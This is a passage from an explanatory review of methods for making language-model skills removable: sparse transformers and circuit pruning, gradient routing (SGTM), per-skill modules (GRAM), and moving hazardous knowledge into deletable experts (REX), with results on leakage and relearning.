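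The division of neurons between domains seems to form mainly during pre-training. In OLMoE, one of the six models, Zhou and colleagues found that neurons for different domains were already well separated after 20 billion tokens of training. The importance of individual neurons kept changing after that, and their rankings at the first and last pre-training checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.34. Instruction tuning changed the rankings much less, and later stages hardly changed them at all. Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to gather a scattered skill into a few experts, so engineers who want cleanly removable experts may have to plan for them from the start of training.

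## Training models so that skills can be removed cleanly

In the parity experiment, group lasso began to untangle skills only after the network had learned them. Researchers have also tried to keep skills apart while a model is still learning. One approach allows so few connections that circuits have little room to spread. Another reserves part of the network for a chosen skill and directs the training for that skill there.

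### Transformers with few connections

At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code while limiting the number of nonzero weights. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many neurons would use up scarce connections, so training tends to produce compact circuits.

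To measure how compact the circuits were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For example, the model has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, or track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which typically means the right answer has a probability of about 86%.

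Their search gives a trainable number $\tau_i$ to every node, which is a neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one dimension of the stream. The number determines whether the node keeps its activation $x_i$ or stays at its average $\bar{x}_i$ over the training text:

$$x_i' = m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

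Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the $\tau_i$, to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. Because $m_i$ jumps from 0 to 1, its slope is zero almost everywhere, so training can't use it to adjust the $\tau_i$. The researchers used the slope of a smooth curve instead.

Unlike greedy pruning, learned masks allow components to be selected together, so the selection can account for duplicates. They produced much smaller circuits than attribution scores did at every target loss. With these masks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python equally well.

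### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, which are the nonzero weights that connect nodes. It works as follows:

1. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron becomes positive on either kind of opening quotation mark. A second neuron becomes positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
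3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from that position to the end of the text, where its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the string-closing circuit uses only 9 of them. The other 32 may serve other behaviours, so deleting these components could affect more than string closing. Gao and colleagues also found that some, but not all, of the nodes keep a single meaning across Python code in general. A circuit that counts nested brackets is harder to isolate, because its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model.

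The researchers tested whether each circuit was sufficient and necessary for its task. When they held everything outside a circuit at its average value, the model could still do the task. When they removed only the circuit, performance on the task fell severely, so the rest of the network could not adequately replace it. They measured this drop only on the circuit's own task and not on the other 19. Deleting each circuit in turn and testing all 20 tasks would show how entangled the circuits are.

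The bracket circuit also helped researchers predict a weakness of the complete model. The circuit averages a signal over all the tokens so far, so a long list should dilute the signal. The complete model did fail to close long nested lists properly, and so did dense models of similar ability.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

A small circuit that performs a task may still differ from the one the full model uses. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the method on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but only some did on the third.

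Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

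In another experiment, the model read sentences with two names and had to choose the pronoun that matched the first. Drori pruned it using only sentences that named one man and one woman. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero. They had probably learned to choose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, which works only when the genders differ.

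For building a narrow model, an improvised circuit is acceptable if it works on all the inputs the model will receive. It is a much worse guide for removing a skill, because deleting the circuit may leave the original mechanism in place. Gao and colleagues' necessity test reduces this concern for their circuits. Drori also replaced pruned activations with zero instead of their average, and thinks in hindsight that averages might have given more faithful circuits. Drori attributes the problem to the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training.

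### What individual weights do

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks in advance. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and computed

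$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{zeroed}}-L_{\text{rule}}}{L_{\text{zeroed}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

where each $L$ is the model's loss. Suppose zeroing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.001. The recovery is 0.9. A good rule also needs a low recovery when the researchers restore the weight everywhere else. They required at least 0.75 in the first case and at most 0.25 in the second, and rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text.

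They checked each rule on ten samples of new text. In one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, 15.0% of the sampled nonzero weights passed reliably, compared with 9.6% in a sparse model of Drori's, 1.5% in Drori's dense model with the same architecture, and 0.4% in Pythia-70M, another dense model. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed.

These results suggest that engineers could prune single weights, a finer unit than neurons. For example, one neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers in general, but its nine input weights have different roles, such as detecting one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers. An engineer might cut one of these connections and leave the others. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim didn't try to remove a skill this way, and they found no reliable rule for most nonzero weights.

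Some of those weights may have a clear role that the rules couldn't express. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule based only on the current token failed completely, but a rule that could look back up to eight tokens passed easily.

### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and they can't skip much work when the zeros are scattered. Gao and colleagues consider it unlikely that sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones. Sparse models therefore don't suit an engineer who wants a narrow model to reduce computing costs.

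They also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. The main models in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) have about 416 million weights, but at the highest sparsity, 90%, only about 42 million are nonzero. Making a model sparser at a fixed size gives simpler circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and better predictions, but takes more compute.

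Sparse models might still help engineers find skills in dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which then became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This preliminary result shows that the bridges can locate a signal in a dense model, but the researchers didn't use them to delete a skill.

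### Reserving weights for one skill

Sparse training is meant to separate everything the model learns. Separating one skill that the developer already wants to control takes much less compute. In 2024, Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, which limits the parts of a network that each piece of training text can change. If text about the unwanted skill changes only a reserved part, deleting that part after training should remove the skill.

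Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They reserve a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer, then treat the training text in three ways:

| Training text | Reserved weights in the forward pass | Weights that the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted skill | Active | Reserved weights only |
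| Confidently labelled as something else | Set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Active | All weights |

The whole network makes predictions on text about the unwanted skill, so the reserved weights can build on general language ability without changing it. Text confidently labeled as being about something else trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights. After training, the researchers permanently set those weights to zero.

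The original version of gradient routing blocked gradients at the activations. Training computes gradients backwards from the output, so blocking them in one layer also changes what earlier layers learn. SGTM computes all the gradients normally, then discards those for weights that the text shouldn't change. The original version also let the unwanted text update some layers and output weights outside the reserved part, so knowledge could end up there.

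### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. For comparison, they trained other models on filtered text. A weak filter removed the articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

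They expressed each loss as a compute penalty, based on how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. If an ordinary model would need only 62% of its full training compute, the penalty is 38%. A negative penalty means the model does better than the ordinary one.

| Method | Penalty on biology (%) | Penalty on related subjects (%) | Penalty on general knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
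| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |

SGTM removed the most knowledge of biology and kept much more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did, but it was the only method that worsened the model's general knowledge. The filtered models improved there because they trained for the same number of steps and so trained on more of the remaining articles.

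Every method made the models worse at the related subjects, even the weak filter, which removed no articles about them and reserved no weights. Some of what a model learns from biology articles helps it predict articles about medicine. Keeping circuits apart can't prevent this loss, because the subjects share knowledge. The penalties measure how well a model predicts text, which may not reflect how well it can use the knowledge. The models were too small to get meaningful scores on WMDP, the exam on hazardous knowledge.

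### Text with missing labels

Document labels are often wrong, which makes filtering harder. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier used by O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. It removed over 8% of the training data.

The researchers tested SGTM with missing labels by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then trying to remove the models' ability to predict Spanish. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled, so these could update any weight. They then worked out how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to train on to predict Spanish as well as the SGTM model did after the deletion. The leakage is that amount divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish.

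With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million tokens of Spanish without masking. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage, which is the ratio of the second amount to the first, was therefore 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from anything the filter misses. In the largest model, leakage stayed at or below about 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

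This is probably because the reserved weights become good at Spanish early, from the labelled stories. Unlabelled Spanish then activates those weights and mostly changes them rather than the rest of the network. Cloud and colleagues had predicted this effect and called it absorption. Shilov and colleagues found support for it by measuring gradients without masking. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced larger gradients in the reserved part than elsewhere, and English text did the reverse.

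SGTM tolerates missing labels, but it leaves the model worse at the skills it is meant to keep. When filtering missed only 1% of the Spanish, the SGTM model ended up about as good at English as the filtered model had been after 80% of its training. SGTM is therefore most useful when a developer can't label the data well and even a small amount of missed text would be dangerous.

### Relearning after the deletion

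In the experiments with place names, models quickly regained a skill after pruning, but there was no control model that had never learned it. Here the filtered models come close to being such a control. Shilov and colleagues retrained each Wikipedia model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model:

| Method | Steps needed | Biology tokens needed (millions) |
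|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 |

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains a finished model to produce meaningless activations on unwanted text. The knowledge was easy to recover after RMU, but the SGTM model relearned biology about as slowly as a model trained without biology text. By this measure, SGTM had removed the knowledge rather than just disrupting it.

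A generally weaker model might also learn slowly. To test this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when they were about as good at general knowledge as the SGTM model, and then retrained them on biology. The SGTM model took about as many steps to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, so general weakness doesn't explain its resistance. Its loss on biology fell faster at first, though, which suggests that a little of the knowledge was still easy to recover.

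Relearning tests only cover changes to the weights. Someone can also put the missing information in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their models to be as vulnerable to this as models trained on filtered data.

### Several removable modules in one model

A developer may want to withhold different skills from different users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends the approach to several skills at once. Its method, GRAM, gives every layer a small feed-forward module for each skill. The label on the training text determines which module is active, so GRAM needs no router. After training, the developer can switch each module on or off. Four modules allow 16 combinations, while filtering would require a separate model for each combination.

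The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained mostly on web text, code and scientific papers. The four removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, represented by the programming language Lisp. GRAM removed subjects as effectively as filtering did and preserved the others equally well. Switching on several modules together did not make the model worse.

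The separation during training was less strict than in SGTM. Training on text about a removable subject always updated that subject's module, but half of the time it also updated the shared weights. Updating the shared weights helps the model learn the subject but makes removal less clean.

In an earlier test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues scored each model by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. With the module for stories about deadlines switched off, the GRAM model scored 0.61 on those stories, and a filtered model scored 0.65. Both could still predict much of a deadline story because it has a lot in common with other stories. With a topic's module switched on, GRAM averaged 0.95 on that topic, compared with 0.96 for filtering.

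Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, both filtering and GRAM had a larger effect on the removed subjects but still did little harm to performance on other subjects. This is better evidence about scale than SGTM's experiments, though 5 billion parameters is still small. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, but that test used only about half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues expect more retraining to bring back part of the removed knowledge, as it does in filtered models.

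### Moving knowledge into removable experts

SGTM and GRAM don't help a developer whose model has already finished its initial training. In Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, the researchers tried to move hazardous knowledge within existing mixture-of-experts models. Their method, REX, has four steps:

1. In each layer, it finds the eight experts that the router uses more often for hazardous text than for general text by the widest margin. It adds a copy of each as a new expert and weakens the original.
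2. It trains the model further. Hazardous text can update only the new experts, and general text only the old ones. Extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere.
3. It deletes the new experts.
4. It applies RMU to the remaining model to suppress hazardous knowledge that didn't move.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer. Accuracy is in percent, and guessing gives 25% on both exams. The last column shows the biology score after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with life-science material removed.

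| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU | WMDP biology after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| RMU alone | 41.6 | 81.8 | 78.8 |
| New experts deleted, without RMU | 62.9 | 78.6 | |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 77.2 | 63.0 |

Deleting the experts lowered the biology score by only about 20 points, and RMU lowered it by another 30, so only part of the knowledge had moved. Some of the rest was probably in attention heads and other components that REX doesn't train during the move. Still, the choice of experts clearly mattered. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of random old experts left it at 78.9%.

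Jin and colleagues say that deleting the new experts changes the finished model's MMLU score by less than three points. Compared with the original Qwen model, however, the score fell by 5.2 points. Much of the loss was in biology and health subjects. The Wikipedia experiment also showed losses in related subjects.

The paper's most impressive result also depends on when the new experts are deleted. If the developer fine-tunes the model with them in place and deletes them afterwards, the biology score is only 42.8%. The router continues to send related text to those experts, so deleting them removes much of what the model relearned. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the new experts, so the 63.0% in the table is a better guide for that case, and it followed fine-tuning that didn't target biology. Deliberate training on hazardous text would be a harder test, which the paper's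 main experiments don't include.

REX therefore makes relearning slower than RMU alone does, but it doesn't match SGTM's resistance to relearning. This is probably because SGTM largely keeps the knowledge out of the other weights from the start, while REX has to remove it from weights that have already learned it. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Choosing the skill in advance

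All three methods require a developer to name the unwanted skill and collect examples of it, before the initial training for SGTM and GRAM and before a further round of training for REX. A skill that seems harmless at first gets no module, so developers can't remove it later by switching one off. Sparse training doesn't require a list of skills, but it takes too much compute to use on large models.

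Adding a module for every skill that might matter later is possible only up to a point. In the experiments with children's stories, Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of text the same. The model still learned the topics, and each could still be removed separately, but slightly more of each topic remained after deletion.

Strict separation can also prevent the model from learning the reserved skill properly. With full masking, the Wikipedia model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology even before the deletion, so it would have been of little use to a trusted biologist. Shilov and colleagues reduced this penalty to 30% by reserving more neurons and letting biology text update some shared weights. But the deletion then removed less of the skill, leaving a penalty of 88% instead of 99%. A developer who wants both a capable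 full model and a safe reduced one has to accept some leakage.

These methods produce a general model without a few chosen skills, and using them to make a narrow model would be harder. A developer could reserve most of the network for everything except programming, then delete that part. But the part that remains would need its own copy of any general skill that programming requires. If it trained only on code, it might also miss the broad training that the parity networks needed to learn their hardest task. Unlabelled text, which updates every weight, could supply some of those general skills, but it would also bring in unwanted ones.
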